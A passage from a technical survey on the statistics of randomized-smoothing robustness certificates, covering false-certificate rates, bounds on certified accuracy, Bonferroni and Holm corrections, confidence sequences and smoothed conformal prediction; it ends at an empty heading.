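If researchers run CERTIFY once on each of m images with failure probability α, the expected number of false certificates is at most αm. This follows because expected values add, even if the runs share noise. With α = 0.001, the expected number is at most 10 for 10,000 images and 0.5 for 500.

The probability of at least one false certificate grows much faster. If the runs use independent noise, it is at most

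1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

At α = 0.001, this limit is 39% for 500 images, passes 50% at 693, and reaches 99.995% for 10,000. Statisticians call the probability of at least one such error the family-wise error rate, a term that *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) applies to smoothing tests. If the runs are not independent, the formula no longer holds and the general limit is αm, which is 50% for 500 images but uninformative for 1,000 or more, because it is then at least 100%.

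The probability of at least one false certificate reaches the 99.995% limit only if every image fails at the full rate α, and real networks probably fail much less often. If the average rate were one in a million, a test set of 10,000 images would have only about a 1% chance of containing a false certificate.

Anyone who needs all the certificates to be true at once can use a smaller α for each image, for example with the Bonferroni and Holm corrections in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), which reduce the radius only slightly. This is less necessary when a paper reports only a percentage, since ten false certificates among 10,000 images change the result by 0.1 percentage points.

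The number of false certificates is also unlikely to be far above its expected value. If the noise is independent, the binomial distribution gives a probability of at least 99.9% of no more than 21 false certificates among 10,000 images, and of no more than 4 among 500.

### Approximate and true certified accuracy

Cohen and colleagues define the certified accuracy at radius r as the share of test images for which g returns the correct label and keeps it under every perturbation shorter than r. Since they can only estimate g, they report the "approximate certified accuracy", the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct label with a radius of at least r. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still uses this measure under almost the same name, but many papers drop the word "approximate".

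Theorem 6, in an appendix to the paper by Cohen and colleagues, converts the approximate figure into a lower bound on the true one. An image is good if g labels it correctly and robustly at radius r, and bad otherwise. Let m_good and m_bad be the numbers of good and bad images, and let Y be the number that CERTIFY counts as correct and robust. We know Y but not m_good.

1. Split Y into Y_good, the number of good images that CERTIFY counted, and Y_bad, the number of bad ones.
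2. CERTIFY can count a bad image only by issuing a false certificate for it, which has probability at most α. The expected value of Y_bad is therefore at most α·m_bad, and its variance is at most α(1 − α)·m_bad.
3. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded random numbers is likely to exceed its expected value. Here it shows that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, Y_bad ≤ α·m_bad + √(2·m_bad·α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3.
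4. There are at least as many good images as CERTIFY counted, so m_good ≥ Y − Y_bad. Insert the limit from step 3, replace m_bad by m under the square root and by m − m_good elsewhere, solve for m_good, and divide by m.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise in all m runs,

true certified accuracy ≥ [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

The theorem has two failure probabilities, which the user can choose separately. The first, α, applies to each run of CERTIFY, and the second, ρ, applies to the statement about the whole test set.

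Cohen and colleagues reported an approximate certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, using 500 images. With α = ρ = 0.001, the formula subtracts 0.10 percentage points for α, 0.53 for the square root and 0.46 for the last term. Dividing by 1 − α then gives a lower bound of 48.0%. On CIFAR-10 they ran certification on all 10,000 test images and found 43% at the same radius. The three terms are then 0.10, 0.12 and 0.02 points, and the lower bound is 42.8%.

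Bernstein's inequality is somewhat loose when the expected number of failures is so small. Replacing it with exact binomial probabilities raises the bounds to 48.4% and 42.9%.

Cohen and colleagues checked the size of the correction on 500 ImageNet images with σ = 0.25 and α = ρ = 0.001. They plotted the approximate accuracy and the lower bound against the radius and found the difference "so negligible that the lines almost overlap". They therefore left the correction out of their main results.

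Their lower bound holds for one radius at a time, so ρ doesn't cover a radius chosen because it looks most impressive on the curve. A certificate can be false only if CERTIFY has overestimated p_A, and whether it has done so doesn't depend on the radius r. The number of overestimates therefore limits the error at every radius simultaneously. With 500 images, there are at most 4 overestimates with probability at least 99.9%, so lowering the whole curve by 4/500, or 0.8 percentage points, gives a bound that holds for all radii together with that probability.

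Both versions of the bound require independent noise for different images. If an experiment reused the same noise, the overestimates could occur together. In the extreme case, a test set consists of 10,000 copies of one picture and every run uses the same draws, so either all of the certificates are false or none are. The expected number of false certificates is still at most 10, but there could be a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 are false. Without independence, Markov's inequality still gives a weaker guarantee. The probability that at least 2% of the images have a false certificate is at most 0.001/0.02, or 5%, however many images there are.

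False certificates make the approximate accuracy too high, but the allowance for sampling error makes it too low, because some images whose true p_A is large enough for radius r fail to get a certificate at that radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates this loss of accuracy compared with using an unlimited number of noisy copies. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss averaged over different thresholds for p_A is at most roughly z_α/√n, where n is the number of copies and z_α is the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability α. For α = 0.001, z_α is 3.09, so the average loss is up to about 1 percentage point with 100,000 copies and 3 points with 10,000.

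This loss can easily exceed the gain from false certificates, which is at most 0.1 points on average. An approximate certified accuracy is therefore more likely to understate the true figure than to overstate it. Theorem 6 is still useful because it gives a guarantee, whereas the size of the understatement depends on how p_A is spread across the test images.

### The share of certificates that are false

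The share of false certificates among those issued can be far larger than α, because it also depends on how many true certificates there are.

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 images, 9,000 have two labels that are almost exactly tied under noise, and f behaves like a linear classifier near them. On 20 images, f returns one label very consistently. On the remaining 980, no label comes close to half of the votes, so CERTIFY practically always abstains. CERTIFY issues a certificate for each tied image in about 0.1% of runs, and that certificate is false. The expected result is 9 false certificates and 20 true ones, so about 31% of the certificates are false even though CERTIFY's guarantee holds for every image.

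Medical screening for a rare disease has the same problem. Even an accurate test can produce many false alarms for each real case, because nearly everyone tested is healthy.

Different papers use similar names for different rates. In an appendix, Zargarbashi and colleagues distinguish the false positive rate, the probability that a non-robust input is approved, from the probability that a randomly chosen input is both non-robust and approved. In the example above, these rates are about 0.1% (9 of roughly 9,000) and 0.09% (9 of 10,000). Someone who holds a certificate and wonders how many like it are false needs a third rate, the share of approved inputs that are not robust, which is 31% in the example.

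Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) write in *LipNeXt*, a paper on networks with deterministic certificates, that smoothing methods typically keep "false positive rates below 0.1%". This is correct if the rate means the probability that a non-robust input gets a certificate, but wrong if it means the share of certificates that are false.

That share can even be 100%, as with the "dog" certificates in the earlier example. *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference* (2026), an econometrics paper, simulates such a case. Its procedure certifies that a statistical test has an error rate of at most 10%, and is allowed to issue a false certificate in at most 5% of runs. The simulation set the true error rate at 10.16%, so every certificate issued was false. Across four settings with 20,000 runs each, the procedure issued certificates in 4.3% to 4.7% of runs, within the 5% limit.

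*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) defines the false discovery proportion as the number of false certifications divided by the number of all certifications, or zero if there are none. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this proportion. Some procedures control this rate directly, but running CERTIFY separately on each image at α = 0.001 does not.

Real test sets rarely resemble the hypothetical one, which has a huge number of near-ties and almost no robust images. Cohen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. On ImageNet, PREDICT abstained on 1% of images when it used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which suggests that near-ties between two labels are uncommon. If 100 images in a test set of 10,000 were tied, the expected number of false certificates from them would be 0.1.

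The false certificates in the example would also have tiny radii. When two labels are tied and CERTIFY still issues a certificate from 100,000 copies, the average radius is about 0.001σ by a normal approximation. Anyone who counts only certificates with a useful radius, such as 0.5, would discard all of them. False certificates at a useful radius would come from images whose true radius is just below it. For the linear classifier in the previous section, CERTIFY overestimated the radius by 0.01 only about once in a million runs, so a test set would need many images in a very narrow band below the useful radius for false certificates to be likely.

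The CIFAR-10 result shows how small the share of false certificates is in practice. CERTIFY counted about 4,300 of the 10,000 images as correct and robust at radius 0.5. Even if every bad image failed at the maximum rate, the expected number of false certificates among the 4,300 would be about 6, or 0.13%. The binomial calculation behind the 42.9% bound gives at most 14 false certificates, or 0.33%, with a probability of at least 99.9%.

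### The error from choosing the test images

Theorem 6 is about the particular images in the test set. Readers usually want to know how the classifier would do on other images of the same kind, and for that question the choice of test images is a further source of error. If the images are a random sample and the measured accuracy is a, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96·√(a(1 − a)/m).

For 49% on 500 images, the margin is ±4.4 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues took every 100th image from the ImageNet validation set, which isn't strictly a random sample, but the formula still gives a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty. Certification is slow, which is a practical reason to use so few images. At their usual setting of 100,000 noisy copies per image, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE*.

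The table compares this margin with the correction from Theorem 6, for an observed accuracy of 49% and α = ρ = 0.001.

| Test images | Correction for false certificates | Margin for the choice of images |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.7 points | ±6.2 points |
| 500 | 1.0 points | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | ±1.0 points |

The margin for the choice of images is computed at 95% confidence and the correction at 99.9%, so the comparison understates the margin relative to the correction. At 95% confidence (ρ = 0.05), the correction for 500 images falls to 0.6 points.

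If the goal is a statement about new images, the correction can be smaller still. Let A be the true certified accuracy over the whole population of images, and let q be the probability that CERTIFY counts a randomly chosen image as correct and robust. Good images contribute at most A to q, and bad ones contribute at most α(1 − A), so

A ≥ (q − α)/(1 − α).

If the images and the noise are independent, the number of images that CERTIFY counts follows a binomial distribution with probability q. An ordinary confidence interval for q therefore accounts for the randomness in both the choice of images and the noise. For 245 out of 500 images (49%), the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for q starts at about 44.5%, more than four percentage points lower, because the number of images is small. Converting this into a lower limit for A, which allows for false certificates, subtracts only about 0.06 points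 more.

Small test sets are still common. Hu and colleagues say that smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations have used at most 1,000 images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies 250 ImageNet images, each from a different class, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points.

Even so, progress since 2019 has been large enough to see clearly. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report 64.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, again with α = 0.001, for a method that removes noise with a diffusion model before a large pretrained classifier labels the image. That is 15 points above the 49% reported by Cohen and colleagues.

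Smaller differences are harder to interpret. At radius 1.5, Sun, Mao and Vechev's new method has a certified accuracy of 33.6%, compared with 30.8% for its closest competitor. Every percentage in their ImageNet comparison is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that they used 500 images. If so, the lead is 14 images. Testing both methods on the same images removes some of the sampling error, because only the images they disagree on affect the comparison. But if they disagreed on more than about 51 images, a lead of 14 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. The new method's leads at radii 0.5 and 1.0 are larger, at 4.8 and 7.0 percentage points.

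Deterministic certificates avoid sampling noise but have the same uncertainty about the choice of images. Hu and colleagues argue that a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where a certificate must be certain. This objection is reasonable if a single false certificate would be a disaster, but it matters much less when comparing accuracies. On ImageNet at radius 1, the best network from Hu and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, while the diffusion-based method reaches 52.4% in the experiments of Sun, Mao and Vechev, so a correction of about one point for false certificates hardly affects the 30-point gap.

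The simple margin of error relies on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on testing language models, shows that intervals based on this approximation can be too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The approximation is also poor at large radii, where few images are certified. If none of 250 images is certified at some radius, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the exact 95% interval for the share of images that CERTIFY would certify extends to about 1.5%.

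## How many tests can share one failure probability?

Any number of tests can share one failure probability α if their separate levels add up to no more than α. This follows from the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one test failing is at most the sum of the tests' failure probabilities. Splitting α usually reduces the certified radius only slightly. The guarantee no longer holds if several tests each use the full α.

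### Repeated tests on one input

Suppose CERTIFY abstains on an image and the operator reruns it with new noise until it issues a certificate. Each run can fail with probability up to α, so the probability that at least one of ten runs fails is at most 10α. For one of the previous section's tied images, about one run in 1,000 issues a certificate, and that certificate is false. The operator will therefore eventually get a false certificate. This takes about 30 hours on average at the 110 seconds per run that Cohen and colleagues reported.

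Keeping the largest radius from several successful runs has the same problem. With p_A = 0.99 and 100,000 copies, the highest of ten lower limits exceeds p_A about 0.93% of the time, ten times as often as a single limit does. The operator could use α/10 for each of the ten runs, but a single run with a million copies at the full α makes better use of the same computation.

One can also try several noise levels σ and keep the certificate with the largest radius. If there are four noise levels and each test has level α/4, all four certificates are true with probability at least 1 − α, so the chosen one is true with at least that probability. In the running example (99,000 of 100,000 votes, σ = 0.5), testing at α/4 instead of α lowers the radius from 1.145 to 1.143. However, each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, and the certificate covers only the one with the chosen σ. If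 a deployed system picks σ anew for every input, a perturbation could make it switch to another noise level, however small α is.

Adding samples after looking at the count is easier to overlook. Suppose the operator counts 10,000 votes, finds the radius slightly too small, and draws 90,000 more. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance, but here the size depends on the votes. Testing at both sizes, each time with the full α, can fail with probability up to 2α. If the operator checks after every vote from the 100th to the 100,000th, the probability that at least one bound exceeds p_A is roughly 3%, by a normal approximation for p_A near one half.

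*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses early votes to choose the sample size. The method computes a rough interval for p_A from a first batch, then looks up how many copies will keep the expected loss of radius below a limit such as 0.05. It draws the remaining copies and certifies from both batches together, at the full α. On ImageNet with σ = 1, this cut the certification time from 962 minutes to 250. Because the first batch is reused, the stated α no longer follows from the Clopper–Pearson theorem. The harm is probably small, since the rule tends to give more copies to pictures whose first votes look good, so a lucky first batch makes up a smaller share of the total. Choosing the label from the first batch and counting only new votes for it would restore the guarantee.

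### Confidence sequences

A fixed sample size is wasteful when we only need to know whether a picture is safe at a given radius. Voráček's example is deciding whether a probability of 0.5 is above or below 0.4. After 1,000 samples, the chance of a wrong answer is already about two in a billion, so the other 99,000 samples in a standard run add almost nothing. On a difficult picture, 100,000 samples may be too few, but by then the operator has used all of α and can't test again.

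A confidence sequence solves both problems. It provides a lower limit Lₙ after every sample size n, such that

P(Lₙ ≤ p for every n) ≥ 1 − α,

where p is the true probability of the label. The operator can look at the limits as often as they like and stop at any time, for any reason, because all the limits are correct together with probability at least 1 − α.

Voráček's simplest construction works as follows.

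1. Draw noisy copies one at a time, and compute a new lower limit only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, n = 2ᵏ.
2. Compute that limit at level α/(k(k + 1)).
3. At all other times, use the highest limit so far.

The levels add up to α. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … is (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …, where everything cancels except the 1. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the limits is too high is at most α.

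With α = 0.001, the tests at 2, 4 and 8 copies use up three quarters of α, yet even a unanimous vote at those sizes can't raise the limit above one half. The first test that could produce a certificate is at 16 copies. By 131,072 copies, the level has fallen to α/306, or about 3.3 in a million. If 99% of the votes go to the guessed label and σ is 0.5, the radius at that point is still 1.140, which is 0.007 less than the 1.147 from a single test planned at that size, without the freedom to stop at any time.

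Testing only at powers of two keeps the confidence intervals from widening much. The width of an interval grows with the square root of ln(1/level). If the operator tested after every copy, the levels would have to shrink slightly faster than 1/n to have a finite sum, so ln(1/level) would grow like ln n. With doubling, the operator has run only about log₂ n tests by sample size n, so ln(1/level) grows like ln ln n. Voráček shows that no confidence sequence can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Between tests, the latest limit is slightly out of date, but it uses more than half of the current sample.

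Voráček also describes a confidence sequence based on imaginary bets. For each candidate probability p, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each vote will go to the guessed label, at odds that would be fair if p were the true probability. If p is the true probability, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. The method rules out p as soon as the wealth in the game for p reaches 1/α. Its intervals are wider in the long run than those from the doubling schedule, but it often needs fewer samples in practice.

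The table shows the average number of samples needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is robust at a given radius, with σ = 1. The comparison method, by Horváth and colleagues, tests at up to four fixed sample sizes (100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000) and gives each test α/4. In these experiments, the union-bound version multiplied the sample size by 1.1 between tests instead of doubling it, with levels that again add up to α.

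| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed sizes | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Union-bound sequence | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting sequence | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

All three methods need far fewer than the usual 100,000 samples, so most of the saving comes from stopping early, whichever method is used. The advantage over four fixed sample sizes depends on the network. After retraining, the union-bound sequence needed 2,665, 1,674 and 3,717 samples, 22% to 36% fewer than the comparison method.

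Part of the saving comes from stopping early on pictures that can't get a certificate, which requires an upper limit for p as well as a lower one. If the upper limit is wrong, the operator loses a true certificate but doesn't issue a false one. Confidence sequences don't enlarge the radius, because sampling stops as soon as there is enough evidence to decide whether to certify the chosen radius.

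### Several bounds for one prediction

A single certificate can contain several estimates. The general radius formula needs a lower limit for the top label and an upper limit for the runner-up, but nobody knows for certain which label is the runner-up. Delattre and colleagues first consider bounding the probability of every label separately. With c labels, each bound has level α/c, which is one in a million for ImageNet's 1,000 labels when α = 0.001. This stricter level makes the radius somewhat smaller.

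They group labels so that fewer bounds have to share α. A first batch of 100 copies identifies the top label and the runner-up, and all other labels start out in one group. If the group has more votes than the runner-up, its most common label becomes a separate category, and this repeats until the group is no longer ahead. A second batch gives a lower bound on the probability of the top label and an upper bound on the probability of each other category. No label can be more probable than the group that contains it, so the highest of these upper bounds also covers the true runner-up. There are typically three to five categories, and each bound gets an equal share of α.

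Voráček uses only two bounds and divides α between them. Two bounds are enough if a separate batch chooses the top label, although Delattre and colleagues call this approach an error and offer a numerical counterexample. The upper bound comes from whichever other label has the most votes. The true runner-up has at most that many votes, so its upper bound can't be higher. The computed bound is therefore too low only if the true runner-up's bound is too low, which has a probability of at most α/2 if α is split equally. This argument fails if the same votes also choose the top label, because the lower bound then belongs to a label selected for its high count.

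### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction gives each of m tests the level α/m, which controls the family-wise error. The Holm correction gives the same guarantee but can accept more results.

Suppose an operator wants to know which of four images are robust at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. This radius requires p_A above Φ(1), or 0.841. Each image's p-value is the probability of getting at least as many votes for the guessed label as CERTIFY observed, if that label's true probability were exactly 0.841. A small p-value is evidence that the image is robust. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with α/4, α/3, α/2 and α in turn. It stops at the first p-value above its level.

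| Image | p-value | Bonferroni level | Holm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| B | 0.0003 | 0.00025 | 0.00033 |
| C | 0.0004 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |
| D | 0.002 | 0.00025 | 0.001 |

Bonferroni certifies only image A, while Holm certifies A, B and C. Holm tests the images in order of p-value and stops at the first failure, so if B had a p-value of 0.00035, C would get no certificate even though C's p-value is below 0.0005.

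To see why Holm is valid, let m₀ be the number of images that should not be certified because their p_A is 0.841 or less. Until one of these images is certified, all m₀ remain, so the level is at most α/m₀. The first wrong certificate therefore requires one of them to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less. This has a probability of at most α/m₀ for each image, so the probability of any wrong certificate is at most α.

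Holm's method needs a radius chosen in advance. An operator who wants the largest radius for each image can use Bonferroni, which works directly with lower limits. For 10,000 images, the level for each image is one in ten million, and the radius in the running example falls from 1.145 to 1.133.

### Pixels and graph nodes

Segmentation models label every pixel of an image, so one image can require millions of tests. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* introduces SegCertify, which uses the same noisy copies for all pixels and tests whether each pixel's top label has a probability above a threshold τ. Pixels that fail the test get no label, and all the others share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). With probability at least 1 − α, all the remaining labels are certified correctly. This confidence applies to all of them together, although *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation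 using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which builds on SegCertify, describes it for a single pixel.

The street scenes in the SegCertify experiments have 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, or about 2.1 million. With τ = 0.75, 100 copies and α = 0.001, a single test requires 89 of the 100 votes. Bonferroni lowers the level for each pixel to about 5 in 10 billion, but this raises the requirement only to 98 votes. On these images, the procedure labelled 88% of pixels correctly and abstained on 6%, with σ = 0.25, a certified radius of 0.17 and a model run at half resolution.

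Those figures use Holm, but switching to Bonferroni changed the accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points in most settings and 1.25 points in the worst case. The difference is usually small because the binomial probabilities let Holm accept pixels with 97 votes only once no more than about 23% of all pixels remain to be tested, and pixels with 96 votes only once fewer than 3% remain. Holm takes about 0.1 seconds, so there is little reason not to use it.

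A user who can tolerate a few wrong pixels can control the probability of k or more false certificates instead of the probability of at least one. The simplest way is to test each of N pixels at level kα/N. The expected number of false certificates is then at most kα, so by Markov's inequality the probability of k or more is at most α. With k = 100, the number of votes required for the street scenes falls from 98 to 96. In a simulation with a million components, *Scalable Certified Segmentation* found that allowing even one error greatly increased the number of certified components.

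The same approach suits graphs, where a model labels every node. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* computes how many labels are guaranteed to survive an attack on the whole input. An attacker has to choose one perturbation for all the outputs, and it may flip some labels but not others. The calculation combines the certificates for all the outputs, so they all have to be true at once. If k of them are false, the computed number of surviving labels is too high by at most k, so allowing a few false certificates can inflate the count only slightly.

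### Shared noise and shared models

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid when the tests depend on one another, because their proofs only add up probabilities. This matters when pixels are tested on the same noisy copies of an image, since one unlucky batch of noise can cause errors at many neighbouring pixels at once.

Dependence is even harder to avoid in certificates against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, train many models on small random samples of the training set and output the label that the most models predict. If only a few training examples are poisoned, most samples contain none of them. The random choice of training examples replaces the Gaussian noise, and the certificate gives the number of examples an attacker can change,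 add or delete without changing that label.

Training 1,000 separate models for each of 10,000 test images would mean training ten million models, which would take far too much computation. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models once and use them for every image, so an unlucky set of training samples could produce false certificates for many images at once. To account for this, they divide the allowed failure probability α equally among the e test images, then divide each image's share, α/e, among the c labels. With α = 0.001, 10,000 images and 10 labels, each bound may fail with a probability of at most one in 100 million. According to their Theorem 3, the probability of even one false certificate in the whole test set is at most α.

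For MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten training digits, each model is trained on 30 examples. If all 1,000 models agree on the label of a test image, the formula certifies that label against changes to 1,300 training examples. Without dividing the failure probability by 10,000, the number would be 1,334. The division reduces the certified size by about 2.5%, but it ensures that the certificates for all 10,000 test images hold simultaneously with probability at least 99.9%. The certified accuracy is then a valid lower bound for this test set at every number of poisoned examples, with no further correction for false certificates.

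*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a hash function to choose training examples deterministically instead of at random. This removes the main source of the sampling error that α covers in the method of Jia and colleagues.

### False discoveries

Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false certificates among those issued, is weaker than controlling the family-wise error. A system that issues 10,000 certificates with a false discovery rate of 1% could have around 100 false ones. Controlling the family-wise error at α = 0.001 would give the system at least a 99.9% chance of issuing no false certificates.

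The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values and finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most iq/m, where q is the permitted rate. It then issues certificates for the i smallest p-values. In the previous section's example, where CERTIFY issued 9 false certificates and 20 true ones, Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 5% would issue the same 20 true certificates and about one false one.

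Unlike Holm's method, this one doesn't carry a guarantee under every kind of dependence between tests. Its proof requires the tests to be independent or to have certain forms of positive dependence. A version that works under any dependence divides q by the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 15 for the 2.1 million pixels of a street scene.

No smoothing certificate seems to control the false discovery rate so far. *Scalable Certified Segmentation* notes that SegCertify could do so, but does not pursue the idea because it would depart from the usual statistical sense of certified robustness. The paper describes this control as limiting the expected number of errors, but it actually limits the expected share of certificates that are false. There is also a practical reason for caution, because a false discovery rate of 1% for a whole street scene could still mean that most of the certificates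 for one pedestrian are false. Family-wise control covers every part of the image, including parts that someone selects afterwards.

### Endless streams

A deployed system may keep receiving inputs indefinitely, so there is no total number to divide α by. If every input gets the same level of 0.1%, the levels add up to infinity. If failures are also independent and occur at the full 0.1% rate, the system will eventually issue a false certificate with probability 1. The long-run share of inputs with false certificates would still be at most 0.1%, which may be good enough for some uses.

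The operator can give the i-th input a level αᵢ such that α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … is at most α. By the union bound, the total failure probability is then at most α, however long the stream runs. Voráček's schedule αᵢ = α/(i(i + 1)) works here too, with i counting inputs instead of sample sizes. Later inputs may depend on earlier results, provided that each input gets new noise after it is chosen.

The radius shrinks slowly even though the levels shrink quickly. The table shows the radius for an input that receives 99,000 of 100,000 votes with σ = 0.5, and the largest radius possible with 100,000 votes.

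| Position in the stream | Level | Radius in the example | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.144 | 3.79σ |
| Millionth | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.117 | 3.39σ |

In the example, even the billionth input, with a level of 10⁻²¹, would have a radius of 1.109. With a fixed number of copies, the radius keeps shrinking extremely slowly, because the allowance for sampling error grows roughly with the square root of ln i. More copies can offset the shrinkage. For the millionth input, 500,000 unanimous votes give exactly the same radius as 100,000 in a single test at α = 0.001.

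An operator can also combine the two schedules by testing the i-th input at 2ᵏ copies with level α/(i(i + 1)k(k + 1)). These levels add up to α over all inputs and sample sizes, so the operator can process an unlimited number of inputs and decide separately for each one when to stop sampling.

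## Which robustness guarantees also average over the data?

CERTIFY's guarantee is pointwise, meaning it holds for each input separately. Marginal guarantees also treat the input as random, so their error rate averages over the inputs a system is likely to receive.

A pointwise guarantee implies a marginal one. If the probability of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for every picture, it is also at most 0.1% for a picture drawn at random from any source. A marginal guarantee doesn't imply a pointwise one, because a procedure with an average error rate of 5% could fail on every input of a kind that makes up 5% of the total, and never on the rest. But marginal guarantees can take much less computation, and they can involve the true label, which CERTIFY's guarantee does not.

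### Conformal prediction

Most work on marginal robustness builds on conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The method needs a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. Each example gets a score for how badly its true label fits, for instance one minus the probability that the classifier gives that label. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new input then contains every label with a score at or below the threshold.

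The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution have this property. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%.

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. For a single calibration set of this size, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

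An attack breaks exchangeability because a perturbed input no longer comes from the same source as the calibration examples. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) found that very small perturbations could push the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction on CIFAR-10 close to zero.

### RSCP and its missing error bound

In 2021, Gendler, Weng, Daniel and Romano combined conformal prediction with smoothing in a method called Randomized Smoothed Conformal Prediction (RSCP). It replaces each score, which must lie between 0 and 1, with its average over Gaussian noise. A perturbation of length r can raise this average from s to at most

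Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ).

RSCP raises the threshold by the same rule. If the set for the clean input contains the true label, the set for every perturbed version within r also contains it, so the coverage stays at 90% or more.

The proof uses the exact average over all possible noise, but in practice RSCP used the average over a finite number of noisy copies, with no allowance for sampling error. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that this made the guarantee invalid. CERTIFY would have the same problem if it put the observed share of votes into the radius formula instead of the Clopper–Pearson limit.

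Fixing this with a confidence bound for each calibration score requires all the bounds to hold at once, because the threshold depends on every score. Yan and colleagues calculate that 10,000 bounds with 99.9% confidence each would give a joint confidence of only 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%. They expected that using much stricter bounds to raise it would hurt performance.

Their repaired method, RSCP+, avoids bounds on the calibration scores by using the sampled average itself as the score. Chance now affects every score, but it affects the calibration examples and the new input in the same way, so the scores remain exchangeable. Sampling error matters only when the proof moves between sampled and ideal scores, which it does once for the clean input and once for the perturbed one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sampled average of N copies falls short of the ideal one by more than

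b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

with probability at most β, and the same limit applies to overshooting.

Let γ be the permitted rate of missing the true label. The papers call this rate α, but it is different from CERTIFY's failure probability. The proof has four steps.

1. Calibrate for a coverage of 1 − γ + 2β. The sampled score of the clean input is then above the threshold with probability at most γ − 2β.
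2. The ideal score of the clean input exceeds its sampled score by more than b with probability at most β.
3. The smoothing bound limits how far a perturbation can raise the ideal score. This step involves no chance.
4. The sampled score of the perturbed input exceeds its ideal score by more than b with probability at most β.

By the union bound, the set misses the true label with probability at most (γ − 2β) + β + β = γ. With γ = 10% and β = 0.1%, as in the experiments of Yan and colleagues, the operator calibrates for 90.2% coverage instead of 90%. The extra 0.2% allows for errors from the noise alone, while the remaining 9.8% of the allowed error also averages over the data. The two can be added because the final guarantee treats both the data and the noise as random.

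The change from 90% to 90.2% is small, but adding b twice raises the threshold a lot. With 256 copies, b is 0.116. If the threshold starts at 0.6, r is 0.125 and σ is 0.25, RSCP would raise the threshold to 0.774, while RSCP+ would raise it to 0.974. If the threshold starts above about 0.64, RSCP+ raises it above 1, the highest possible score, so the set contains every label.

In the experiments, RSCP+ with the original scores returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100, and all 1,000 on ImageNet. Such sets always contain the true label, but they are useless. The uncorrected RSCP averaged 2.1 labels per set on CIFAR-10.

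To get useful sets, Yan and colleagues transformed the scores. They ranked each score among those of 500 further examples, then applied a steep S-shaped curve that pushes most scores towards 0 or 1. Few scores are then close to the threshold, so raising it lets in few extra labels. The average set on CIFAR-10 shrank to 2.29 labels. The same transformation without the allowance for sampling error gave 1.78. With the allowance, using 4,096 copies instead of 256 reduced the average from 2.29 to 1.82. On ImageNet, where r was 0.25, the best version still averaged 59 labels, and getting that low required a tighter inequality than Hoeffding's.

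### Fewer noisy copies

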